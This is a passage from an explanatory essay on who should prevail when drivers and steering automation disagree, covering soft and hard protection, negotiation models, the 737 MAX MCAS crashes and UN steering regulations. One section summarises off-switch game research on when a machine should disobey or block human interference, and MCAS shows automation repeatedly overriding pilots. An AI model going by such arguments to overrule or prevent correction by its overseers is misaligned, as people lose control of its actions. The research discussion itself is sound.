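Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas include the proportion of mistaken drivers who give way to soft protection, but not the proportion of correct drivers who do. The limit of 1/74 assumes that every correct driver pushes through. If 70% of them also gave way, soft protection would stop about 1,329 correct drivers, and hard protection would block only 569 more. The limit would then rise to 1/22 of an accident, making soft protection much less attractive.

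If correct drivers do push through more often than mistaken ones, the push is evidence that the driver is right. Suppose 90% of correct drivers persist, compared with 30% of mistaken ones. About 1,708 correct and 26 mistaken drivers are then still pushing, so the probability that a driver is mistaken falls from 4.3% when the wheel stiffens to 1.5% once the driver has pushed against the resistance. Software that took this into account would lower its estimated probability that the driver is mistaken and stop resisting. Hard protection can't use this evidence if the software discards the driver's input.

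However, drivers may not differ in this way. Someone who has overlooked a car in the blind spot believes the lane is empty and may push just as hard as someone who has checked properly. If 30% of each group persist, the probability stays at 4.3% and the push carries no information about the danger. Soft protection at least gives the driver a reason to look in the mirror again when the wheel stiffens, and a push after that second look would probably be more informative.

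### Why drivers object to being stopped

Inagaki and Sheridan summarise driving-simulator experiments in which Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in both the braking case and the lane change. The automatic action in the lane change was hard protection. Warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, although it prevented accidents better than a warning did.

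The software in these experiments made no errors about the traffic or the driver, so it never wrongly blocked anyone. Drivers still had reservations about hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do or can't do, but are reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. The two cases also differ in that one involves braking and the other steering.

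A real system would wrongly block some drivers, and drivers would probably accept it even less. Inagaki and Sheridan propose soft protection to avoid this problem, because it lets the driver take back authority. They start by arguing for machine intervention, but their position on the lane change is close to that of Abbink and colleagues, who would also let the automation resist the driver as long as the driver can overcome the force. The remaining disagreement is about situations where the driver can't respond in time.

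### Can neither be in charge?

Engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reject the idea that one side has to lead. Rothfuß (2022), in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, calls an interaction "emancipated" if human and machine have an equal right to act. In his driving example, either side can lead badly. A driver who leads can ignore the car's reasonable objection to a manoeuvre, even though the car may have learned about traffic far ahead from other cars. If the automation leads, it can ignore the driver even when its sensors are blocked and the driver has a better view.

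Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, want the machine to condense what it has detected into a position and then negotiate with the driver. They argue that showing drivers everything the car has detected and letting them decide could overload them.

Rothfuß models the negotiation in two ways. In one, each side starts by insisting on the options it values most and gradually lowers the value it will accept, until both accept the same option. The other is a war of attrition, a game in which both sides accumulate losses while they hold out, and the dispute ends when one gives in to avoid losing more. In *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Rothfuss, Schmidt and colleagues expect drivers to accept this kind of assistance, because negotiation theory describes how people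 reach decisions together.

Experiments give some support to negotiation. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy* compares negotiating designs with conventional ones in which either the human or the machine leads. Rothfuß also reports first evidence that negotiation improves both performance and people's ratings. In his driving simulator, people and automation had to choose a route through a grid of streets, and he measured how much travel time poor decisions added. A dispute over a swerve is very different, because a poor decision could kill someone and nobody has time to make a second offer.

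Rothfuß makes equality conditional on both sides being equally good at making the decision and on the machine working reliably. He also keeps the rule that people can switch the machine off. This gives the human the last word, although the human then has to do without the machine's help. Equality leaves open what happens if the two haven't agreed when the car reaches the junction.

In *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) make the automation yield to the human. Their software calculates how much the human's and the automation's inputs differ in direction and strength, and moves the automation's goal towards the human's, faster when the conflict is stronger. In a simulation with goals 0.6 units apart, the automation's goal converged on the human's. Without this adjustment, the conflict never ended.

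The simulated human's goal stayed fixed, so the human only had to wait for the automation to yield. With the paper's formulas and settings, the automation closes at least a third of the remaining difference every second, even without conflict, and a little more than half at full conflict. The simulation also gave the software the human's goal, and no people took part. It shows a way to end a dispute, but the software never assesses whether the human is right.

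### When should a machine obey?

Computer scientists have studied the same question in a more abstract form. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is meant to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once and prevent the human from interfering, propose the action and let the human switch it off, or switch itself off. If the action is holding a car in its lane, acting at once resembles hard protection, while proposing the action resembles soft protection.

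Suppose the software calculates a 90% chance that holding the car in its lane is right, which scores 1 point, and a 10% chance that it is wrong, which loses 5 points. Holding the lane regardless scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average. If the software lets the driver decide, and the driver always decides correctly, the average is 0.9 points. The software should therefore defer to the driver, even though it is probably right, because the driver will stop it only when it is wrong.

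Real drivers make mistakes. If the driver decides correctly with probability p, whichever decision is the right one, deferring is worth

0.9 × p − 0.5 × (1 − p)

This is more than 0.4 when p is above about 64%. If the software is 99% sure, the driver has to be right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same general conclusion mathematically: a machine has reason to defer if it is uncertain and the human is fairly good at choosing. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

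Their model of human error fits steering badly, however. It assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but drivers who stiffen against a correct emergency swerve make a mistake when a great deal is at stake. The game also assumes that waiting for the human has no downside, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in a second.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns from a series of orders. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot works out from past orders what the human wants. If its model of people is correct, this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it does better whenever it rightly disobeys a poor order. It would have no reason to disobey only if the human never gave a poor order.

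The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that chose between ten actions using models that left out some features that mattered to the human. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some would have done better by obeying every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that machines err on the side of obedience for now.

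A car whose software has no feature for a load sticking out of a lorry is like a robot with too few features. The software would classify steering away from the load as a poor order. A test proposed by Milli and colleagues might help. The robot obeys for a trial period and records how often it would have followed the human's first order on its own judgement. If it would have done so too rarely, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. A carmaker could similarly record drivers' objections before giving the software any power to overrule them. The test would not reveal a missing feature that matters only once in a million kilometres.

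In both of these models, the human knows what is good and the machine has to find out. A driver and a car usually agree that a collision would be bad, and disagree because each has detected something different. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the off-switch game to allow for such differences in information. The machine can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, the best policy may be to defer in some situations and not in others, even if the human is perfectly rational.

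Their example is a program that deletes files. The human knows which of two operating systems the computer has, and the machine knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | +3 | −5 |
| Newer system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human should refuse on the older system and agree on the newer one, and the average value is 1. If the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The machine should ask about the newer code because it can crash the computer, whereas the older code can do too little harm to justify letting the human block it. In a car, this would favour letting the driver decide about the interventions that could do most harm if wrong.

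Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less often under the best policy, though it never makes the best joint result worse. Limited communication between the two can have the same effect. If one of them could communicate everything it had observed, the other could safely make the decision alone. A push on a steering wheel communicates far less, because it leaves out the driver's reason.

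### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two aircraft crashes show what can happen when people have the last word in principle but can't use it in time. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea in 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and regulators grounded the model in March 2019. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor.

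The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wing can lose lift. When MCAS calculated that the nose was too high, it moved the horizontal tail to bring it down. MCAS was therefore a kind of protection, as in the lane-change model, because it acted against a danger it had inferred. The safety issues that the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, lists in its review include the dependence on a single sensor, the repeated commands, how far MCAS could move the tail, and how crews recognised and responded to the problem.

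According to the trade publication AirInsight, Boeing had judged that pilots could counter each MCAS command with the control column alone, and assumed that they would respond correctly within 3 seconds. Pilots could also cut off the tail's motor with a switch, but Boeing didn't consider this necessary for countering the failure. Boeing was considering the commands one at a time, but if a second command arrives before the pilots have undone the first, they have to resist both.

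Pilots of earlier 737s could also disagree with automation through force. In the usual account of the design, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim. MCAS bypassed this cutout because Boeing intended the system to work in manoeuvres where the pilot would already be pulling. Pulling back, the pilots' most natural way of disagreeing, therefore did not stop MCAS.

According to flight data seen by lawmakers in Jakarta, the Lion Air pilots were pulling on the column with up to 100 pounds (about 45 kilograms) of force in the last seconds of the flight (Fortune, 2018). The data also indicated that the aircraft was controllable. But the pilots had faced alarms since just after take-off, including a device that shook the column to warn them of a stall, and the captain's instruments gave different readings from the co-pilot's.

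The Indonesian investigators blamed more than the software, listing nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that they also faulted the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier. It quotes their finding that the design and certification of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control".

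The Lion Air case suggests that providing an override does not settle the question of authority. The crew could have switched off the tail's motor, but first they had to work out what was moving the tail. The case also shows a weakness in the lane-change arithmetic, which treats every false alarm as a separate event, when a broken sensor can produce the same false alarm repeatedly. If a driver who is right has a 90% chance of pushing through each time, the chance of doing so ten times in a row is 35%.

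The pilots' continued pulling was also evidence that the software was wrong, but MCAS did not use it. Boeing's *737 Updates* describes a redesigned MCAS that compares two sensors before activating, activates only once, and never moves the tail further than the pilot can counter with the column alone. These changes bring it much closer to soft protection. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* describes the same limits among the FAA's conditions for ending the grounding.

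### How far the comparison with a car goes

On a 737, the column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal tail. MCAS moved the whole horizontal tail, so the nose would go down even if the pilot held the column still. In a car with a mechanical steering linkage, holding the steering wheel still stops the motor from steering further. Steer-by-wire removes this safeguard if the software can turn the road wheels independently of the steering wheel. A series of small corrections by the software could then add up to more than the driver can counter, as happened on the 737.

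Drivers also have much less time than the Lion Air crew, who struggled for about 11 minutes. A driver may have one second to correct a false swerve, with no co-pilot to look for the right switch, and most drivers have had no training for a steering assistance failure. A cutout switch is therefore a poor safeguard. The driver has to be able to stop the swerve by doing what comes naturally, which is pushing the wheel the other way.

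On the other hand, a car can usually brake to a stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, so in many emergencies the machine can slow the car without taking over the steering. A mistaken stop can still cause a rear-end collision, but it doesn't send the car into oncoming traffic. Drivers in Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai's study also accepted automatic braking well. Hard protection of the steering is easier to justify when it is too late to brake and the driver can't respond in time, although nobody can then correct the software if it is wrong.

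## Will drivers still push back when they should?

A driver can stop a false swerve by pushing the wheel the other way, but might fail to push. Suppose the driver beside the cyclist has used the same steering guidance every day for two years, and today the software fails to detect the cyclist.

This driver could fail to resist for at least four reasons. The driver might see the cyclist and feel the wheel turning the wrong way, but trust the car. The driver might have stopped watching the road and not see the cyclist. After two years of help, the driver might be out of practice and steer away too late or too little. Or the driver might have grown so tired of holding the wheel against the motor that they switched the guidance off months ago. With the guidance off, the driver will probably pass this cyclist safely, but will get no help when they make a mistake themselves.

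Fixing one of these problems may not help with another. An alarm for inattentive drivers doesn't give them any practice, and a steering motor that pushes more gently is less tiring to resist but doesn't help a driver who isn't watching the road.

### The case against constant help

In their 2011 critique, *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, De Winter and Dodou accepted that continuous guidance helps drivers follow a path and lowers their workload in simulators. They argued that these benefits don't show whether guidance makes driving safer, because safety depends on what happens when driver and motor disagree, or when the force is wrong or suddenly disappears. They added that automatic lane keeping would work far better if the aim were only accurate steering with little effort on routine roads.

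De Winter and Dodou preferred bandwidth guidance, which acts only when the driver makes a large error, so drivers have little to become dependent on. They thought it might be better to let the automation take over completely, with no driver override, when a serious collision is imminent.

Much of the critique was hypothesis. It acknowledged that there was little research on what happens when shared steering stops or goes wrong, and it took most of its evidence from simpler tasks.

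### Trusting the pull

De Winter and Dodou expected overreliance to be a bigger problem with shared steering than with full automation. When a car steers itself, the driver's job is clearly to monitor it. When the steering wheel only guides the driver with a force, the comfortable response is to give way, which works in every ordinary bend.

Most of the evidence on trust comes from cars that trade control with the driver. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite an experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues in which drivers braked later in a takeover if the automation had always worked before than if it had worked half the time. The drivers may have assumed the car would deal with the situation. Something similar probably happened in the emergency steering experiment after nine reliable drives.

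More reliable guidance can therefore make drivers worse at catching its errors, although it may still be worth having. In a hypothetical case, if drivers miss 10% of 100 errors, 10 go uncorrected. If better software cuts the errors to 10 but drivers miss half of them, 5 go uncorrected.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Supporters of haptic shared control reply that light, continuous guidance keeps drivers involved, because they have their hands on the wheel and feel everything the motor does. De Winter and colleagues present this as a debate, in which De Winter lists the pitfalls of automation and Abbink answers that these pitfalls come from trading control and that sharing it is the solution. After a rebuttal in favour of traded control, the three agree that shared control does better in surroundings of medium complexity and traded control does better in simple ones.

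The motorcyclist experiment supports Abbink's side, since drivers who shared the steering corrected the car sooner than those who traded it. But holding the wheel doesn't guarantee that a driver is watching the road. In the study of distracted drivers, people with fixed guidance tended to loosen their grip and follow the motor. De Winter and colleagues also describe a fatal crash in which a partially automated car hit the side of a truck after its driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. That car traded control, so the crash provides little evidence about guidance, but it does show that reminders to hold the wheel can be ineffective.

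Automation doesn't always reduce attention. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers with a reason to stay attentive sometimes notice more when the car steers itself, probably because they have less to do.

### What happens to a skill when the help stops

Research on transfer of training examines how earlier practice affects people's performance. De Winter and Dodou use it to make two points, one about the moments after help stops and the other about long-term learning.

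In an experiment by Shadmehr and Brashers-Krug, people reached for a target while a robot arm pushed their hand sideways. With practice they learned to move straight despite the push. When the push unexpectedly stopped, their hands curved the other way, roughly mirroring their first errors. This aftereffect occurred because their nervous systems had learned to compensate for the push and kept doing so. A driver who has adapted to the motor's help in bends might similarly steer too little when the motor fails.

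The point about learning rests on the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that help improves performance while it lasts but harms it afterwards, and that stronger guidance does more harm. Winstein and colleagues had people move a lever they couldn't see to a target angle. For one group, a physical block stopped the lever at the right place in 83% of practice trials. For another, the block was present in half the trials at first and 16% at the end. When the block was removed, the group that had practised with it more often was less accurate, particularly after a night's sleep.

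However, nobody could push through that block, so the lever experiment is more like a car that overrules its driver than like a light spring. The driving evidence in the critique is also indirect, because it comes from a vibrating seat, which, as de Winter and Dodou point out, doesn't steer. People without a driving licence used the seat to learn to stay in a lane. They did better, both during practice and later without the vibration, if the seat vibrated when they were more than half a metre from the middle of the lane than if it vibrated when they were closer.

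These learners were acquiring a skill that someone who has driven for twenty years already has and could only lose. De Winter and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead, then stopped for one or two years. They performed worse when they returned, but recovered in about 15 minutes. Experienced drivers might recover as quickly, which would be soon enough on a quiet road but too late if a collision were three seconds away. Drivers with guidance also keep steering every day, so they should lose less skill than people who stop completely.

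Direct evidence that automation erodes skill is scarce. Short-haul pilots had better manual control than long-haul pilots in one flight simulator study, presumably because they land more often, but the two groups flew different aircraft. To prove that automation makes drivers lose skill, researchers would have to persuade some drivers to give it up for a long time while others kept using it.

### Aftereffects in experienced drivers

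Drivers can show aftereffects without forgetting how to drive. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) looked for these aftereffects in a real car in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*. According to Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford University's news service, 22 drivers steered for about 15 seconds along a straight and through a lane change, then let the car drive them back to the start. They did this four times with normal steering, ten with modified steering and six more with normal steering.

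One modification changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so a driver had to turn the steering wheel only 4 degrees, instead of 30, to turn the road wheels 2 degrees. This imitated the more sensitive steering that drivers experience at higher speed, for instance if they gave up control in slow traffic and took it back on a motorway.

The researchers had warned the drivers, who could also try out the steering on the straight. With the more sensitive steering, drivers still tended to turn the wheel too far on their first big movement and then had to correct it, as Harbott explains in Popular Science's *New study*. When the normal ratio returned, they turned the wheel too little. Neither error made them miss the lane change. However, drivers did not need time to adapt after changes in steering torque.

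That difference matters when choosing between designs, because haptic guidance changes only the torque, whereas input mixing also changes the ratio when the driver's share rises. Russell and colleagues' results suggest that a warning alone wouldn't prepare the driver for the change in ratio.

They did not test what happens when a motor that has been helping the driver stops. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) builds on an earlier simulator experiment that did test this, with 32 drivers at 100 km/h. Each driver completed five drives of about seven minutes: one with no guidance, two with different kinds of bandwidth guidance, one with continuous guidance, and one with continuous guidance at double strength. Near the end of each guided drive, the guidance stopped without warning just before a bend.

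With double-strength guidance, drivers' largest deviation from the middle of the lane averaged 0.68 metres in the last bend, after the motor stopped, compared with 0.27 metres in an earlier bend of the same shape. Without any guidance, the average in the last bend was 0.46 metres. The increase was smaller with ordinary continuous guidance (from 0.34 to 0.56 metres), and bandwidth guidance had no identifiable aftereffect. Drivers who had been resisting the continuous guidance tended to move towards the inside of the bend when it stopped, so a driver who is right to resist may also end up badly positioned if the motor suddenly stops.

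The aftereffects were brief. The researchers considered them less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. At their closest to crossing the line after the failure, drivers with double-strength guidance were 3.7 seconds away on average, compared with 2.4 seconds at the worst moment of the unguided drives. That comparison favors the guidance, because the first figure is the worst moment in 14 seconds and the second is the worst in more than six minutes. In the same bend, unguided drivers stayed at least 5.2 seconds from crossing the line.

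Drivers usually realised that continuous guidance had stopped, as its supporters would expect, but most could not tell that bandwidth guidance, which acts only at the edge of the lane, had stopped. Both kinds prevented large errors, although continuous guidance kept drivers closer to the middle of the lane while it worked. The experiment therefore supports the warning about aftereffects of strong guidance, but it does not clearly favour bandwidth guidance.

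### Do drivers use the help to go faster?

A driver may also respond to the added safety by driving faster. Most steering experiments fix the car's speed, so drivers can't do this. Melman and colleagues let 24 drivers choose their own speed in a simulator. The drivers steered a car 1.8 metres wide for 13.9 kilometres between cones that marked a lane 2.2 metres wide, with instructions to drive normally while hitting as few cones as possible.

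Each person drove without guidance and with three kinds of guidance. Continuous guidance was active at any speed. A modified version faded out between 125 and 130 km/h. Bandwidth guidance began only when the software predicted that the car would be more than 0.2 metres from the middle of the lane.

| Guidance | Average speed (km/h) | Time above 125 km/h | Time outside the lane | Workload (out of 100) |
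|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% | 48 |
| Continuous | 113.3 | 23.8% | 3.4% | 33 |
| Continuous, fading out at high speed | 106.4 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 33 |
| Bandwidth | 108.3 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 42 |

Only the ordinary continuous guidance raised speed significantly compared with no guidance. An extra 7.6 km/h makes the braking distance about 15% longer for the same deceleration. It also shortens the time to reach an obstacle 100 metres ahead by about 0.2 seconds, so a driver has less time to notice that the motor is steering wrongly. But the faster drivers spent less than half as much time outside the lane, and the experiment can't show whether they were safer overall.

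The effect may differ in size on ordinary roads. Melman and colleagues explained each system to the drivers and chose a narrow lane to make the systems' benefits obvious. An earlier experiment by Mars and colleagues found no effect on speed, though it compared two separate groups and may have missed a difference. Fading the guidance out at high speed seems a precaution with little downside, since it preserved the improvement in lane keeping and the lower workload.

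### Effort and the off switch

Drivers may find it tiring or annoying to resist a motor. De Winter and Dodou cite reports that drivers who disagreed with haptic guidance had to use more physical effort. But guidance that drivers mostly agree with isn't tiring. In Melman and colleagues' experiment, drivers applied about the same torque with continuous guidance as without it, and reported less work.

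Drivers may not need much strength to keep disagreeing with the automation. With the settings Melman and colleagues used, a driver who preferred to sit 0.2 metres left of the middle on a straight road would have to keep applying only about 0.03 newton metres, roughly the torque from a 17-gram weight hanging from the side of the wheel. A much stiffer motor could make holding that position tiring over a long journey. In the experiment, the 32 drivers applied more torque with the strong guidance than when steering alone but reported a lower workload. However, each drive lasted only seven minutes, and studies of fatigue from resisting guidance for hours are hard to find.

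There is better evidence that drivers switch assistance off because it annoys them. De Winter and colleagues cite a survey by Stiegemeier and colleagues in which drivers explained why they didn't use assistance such as lane keeping. Some said they could stay in the lane by themselves, and others said the system worked badly, distracted them or annoyed them. False alarms also make drivers distrust the system. Bandwidth guidance doesn't necessarily solve this. Some of the 32 drivers found it irritating when the guidance suddenly switched on and off, and they rated one version less satisfying than continuous guidance.

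The survey does not show how often people switch off haptic guidance in particular, or whether they do so after correctly disagreeing with it. This matters because a driver who stops using a system after it pulls the wrong way has pushed back effectively, but has also lost its protection against a later mistake.

### Can fading help build the skill?

If constant help makes people dependent, a car could help less as they improve. *Cyber Racing Coach* tests this with 48 people on a simulated racing track. They drove eight laps without help, then 25 training laps. After a ten-minute break, they drove another eight laps without help. The software controlled the speed, so they only had to steer.

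One group trained with no assistance and another with full assistance. For the third group, the assistance fell from 100 towards 0 as their scores improved, and it was zero in the final laps. A score above 90 counted as a pass and lowered the assistance, while a lower score raised it. A planned curve kept these changes gradual and ensured that even weak drivers eventually drove without assistance.

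| Training | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43 | 68 |
| Full assistance | 39 | 63 |
| Fading assistance | 50 | 87 |

The group with fading assistance did significantly better than the others afterwards and completed every lap. It had also started somewhat ahead, though not significantly, so the gains are a fairer comparison. It improved by about 37 points, compared with 25 for the group without assistance and 24 for the group with full assistance. The fading-assistance group also received advice on how to handle each stage of the assistance, which may have contributed to its improvement.

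Full assistance is meant to cancel the driver's torque, so the drivers who trained with it had hardly any chance to practise steering. Yet they scored about 95 by the end of training, which would have made them look as if they had mastered the track. The cancellation can't have been perfect, because their scores rose from about 80 during training. Still, the result is more relevant to automation that overrules the driver than to light guidance, and even these drivers did no significantly worse than those who practised alone.

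Fading suits a learner on a racing track better than a commuter who bought lane keeping to make driving easier. Fading also trained people to steer without the motor, but no group practised against a motor that was steering the wrong way, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have recognised such an error and pushed back.

A ten-minute break also can't show what people retain after months. Long-term studies of haptic guidance on real roads are scarce, and the newest experiments, this one from 2025 and the motorcyclist experiment from 2026, tested each driver only briefly in a simulator. To find out whether the driver beside the cyclist still pushes back after two years, researchers would need to record everyday drives over that period, including the torque from the driver's hands, where the driver was looking and when the driver switched the guidance off.

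## What do cars on the road and the rules allow?

When the driver beside the cyclist pushes on the wheel, the motor may give way, keep pulling, or resist briefly and then switch off. Carmakers choose between these designs within the rules of the places where they sell the car. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker must show an approval authority that its steering meets United Nations regulations before the car goes on sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

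### Fifty newtons at the rim

The UN rules on steering have long allowed drivers to override steering assistance. A draft of Regulation No. 79 from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2004) explains that drivers can do this at any time by deliberate action, "for example, to avoid an unforeseen object in the road".

Later versions of the regulation limit the force needed to override a lane-keeping system to 50 newtons at the rim of the steering wheel, which is about the weight of 5 kilograms. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the same limit for Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, 50 newtons produces a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton metres.

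Most adults can apply that much torque with two hands, but it is far more than most of the motors in the experiments required. The light spring that Griffiths and Gillespie used exerted at most 0.82 newton metres. Even the stiff motor in the emergency steering experiment would reach 9.5 newton metres only if the driver held the wheel about 29 degrees from the motor's target. Yet seven of the eight drivers who faced a false swerve with that motor crashed. A car's steering can therefore stay within the limit and still be too hard to correct in one second.

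The way laboratories measure the force adds to this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a 2020 amendment lets them use either the car's own torque sensor or an external device such as a steering robot. A test with a robot can show how much force it takes to override the motor, but not how a startled driver would react or how long the driver would need to decide which way to push.

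Regulation No. 79 also covers emergency steering, in which the car swerves automatically to avoid a collision. UNECE requires a warning no later than the start of the swerve, so the driver may get no advance notice. The regulation again limits the override force to 50 newtons. This limit seems to rule out the experimental designs that disconnected the driver from the steering during a swerve, although those designs avoided the most obstacles when the swerve was correct.

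### Controllable in time

Regulation No. 171 also requires carmakers to keep the system's actions controllable for the driver, including when the system fails, and to take the driver's reaction time into account. UNECE suggests several ways to do this, such as limiting how much the system can steer and monitoring the driver. The carmaker describes its approach to the approval authority, which assesses it.

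The regulation also limits sideways acceleration during lane keeping. The acceleration may increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, averaged over half a second. For cars, it normally may not exceed 3 metres per second squared.

If a car on a straight road wrongly steers towards the cyclist as sharply as these limits allow, it moves sideways about 0.1 metres in the first half second and nearly 0.8 metres in the first second. If the gap to the cyclist was 1.25 metres, less than half a metre remains. A driver already holding the wheel might stop the swerve during the first half second, but one who has to look up and reach for the wheel probably won't.

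The regulation also requires the system to reduce its assistance gradually, where that is safe, if it detects a failure. If the system reaches its limits in a bend while the driver isn't steering, it must avoid a sudden loss of support and keep helping as far as it can. These precautions are sensible because drivers in a simulator strayed further after strong guidance stopped in a bend, but they can't help if the software doesn't detect its own failure.

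### Three answers to the same push

Under Regulation No. 171, the driver's steering overrides the system's, but the system may stay active as long as the driver's input has priority. The carmaker can decide whether steering assistance comes back by itself afterward. The regulation also allows designs in which the driver can make a small correction, such as steering around a pothole, without overriding the system. The rule for braking is stricter, because if the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control must stay off until the driver takes a separate action to restart it.

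This leaves room for at least three designs, which behave differently once the car has passed the cyclist:

| Design | While the driver steers left | When the driver relaxes | If the push was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off | The motor resists, then stops steering. | The driver steers alone until they switch assistance on again. | Nobody may be steering. |
| Pauses and resumes | The motor stops steering for a while. | The motor starts steering again. | Nobody may be steering until the assistance resumes. |
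| Continues | The motor keeps pulling towards its own path. | The car returns to that path. | The motor limits how far the car strays. |

A system that switches off when the driver steers makes it clear who is in control, as long as the driver notices the change. But a driver who wants to leave more room for each of five cyclists has to switch the system back on five times, and may decide that it is easier not to steer. A system that pauses and then resumes by itself avoids this, though control passes to the driver and back at each cyclist. Continuous guidance avoids these handovers, but the driver has to hold the wheel against the motor while passing.

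Consumer testers favour systems that let the driver steer along with the automation. When the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began rating the safeguards of partly automated cars in 2024, one of its criteria was that lane centring should not discourage the driver from steering. Euro NCAP, which tests new cars in Europe, gave credit for a similar quality in the assisted-driving grades it introduced in 2020. These ratings can influence what carmakers build, but they don't measure whether drivers who have this feature pay more attention.

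Regulation No. 171 sets a maximum for the override force but no minimum. A carmaker could therefore choose a threshold as low as the 0.2 newton metres in the motorcyclist experiment, which a resting arm can easily exceed. The regulation addresses this danger indirectly, through its general requirement that the car stay controllable, including when the system switches off. The carmaker has to work out how to protect a driver who pushes the wheel by accident.

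### When silence counts as a yes

The 2024 text distinguishes three ways a lane change or other manoeuvre can begin: the driver commands it, the system proposes it and waits for the driver to confirm, or the system announces it and then carries it out. If the driver doesn't answer a proposal, the car must stay in its lane. Once the system may start manoeuvres itself, silence counts as consent, and a driver who disagrees has to act.

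The driver should get at least 3 seconds' notice of such a manoeuvre where possible. That is long enough for a driver watching the road to check a mirror and hold the wheel straight, but it would be short for someone playing a game, as the drivers in van Dintel's simulator were. UNECE tries to prevent this situation by forbidding the system to start a manoeuvre when it detects a disengaged driver.

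The original version of Regulation No. 171 described this third kind of manoeuvre but did not permit it, and left the detailed requirements blank. It also required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds without hands on it, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away for 5 seconds, the car must prompt the driver to look back, and 3 seconds later it must repeat the prompt more forcefully with a sound or vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within another 10 seconds. By then, a car going 100 km/h may have travelled 500 metres since the driver looked away.

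Regulators have since loosened both restrictions. Amendments proposed in December 2024 introduced provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for leaving out the request to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). They became binding in September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Regulators adopted further amendments in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but these cannot have taken effect by early October because UN members have six months to object after notification.

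GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records reservations about the newest amendments. Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments adds new uses and does not correct safety problems in the previous set. The chair of the UN working party said it would welcome safety data from any country.

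The questions from Norway and China matter especially for steering disagreements because drivers with their hands in their laps can't feel the wheel start to turn the wrong way. A camera can confirm that their eyes are on the road, but not that they are ready to step in.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal that would also allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. China objected that this category doesn't fit its road classification, and France said the idea was meant only for the newest version of the regulation. An amended proposal is due for a vote in November 2026.

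### Who prevails in an automated car

The rules are different for Level 3 cars. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, describes the system as "in primary control of the vehicle" while it is driving.

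UNECE says in the introduction to the regulation that the driver can always override the system, but a driver who does so by steering must exceed a threshold of force and duration. The carmaker must set this threshold so that people don't override the system by accident. Regulation No. 171 sets no such minimum. The stricter rule makes sense here because a Level 3 driver may be reading or watching a film and knock the wheel with an elbow.

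As an exception to the driver's final authority, the system may reduce the effect of the driver's input or suppress it if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. This permits what Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection. For example, if a driver wakes with a start and pulls the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane, the car may not follow. But the exception depends on what the software detects, so it also applies when the software mistakes spray for a lorry and the driver is trying to avoid a real hazard.

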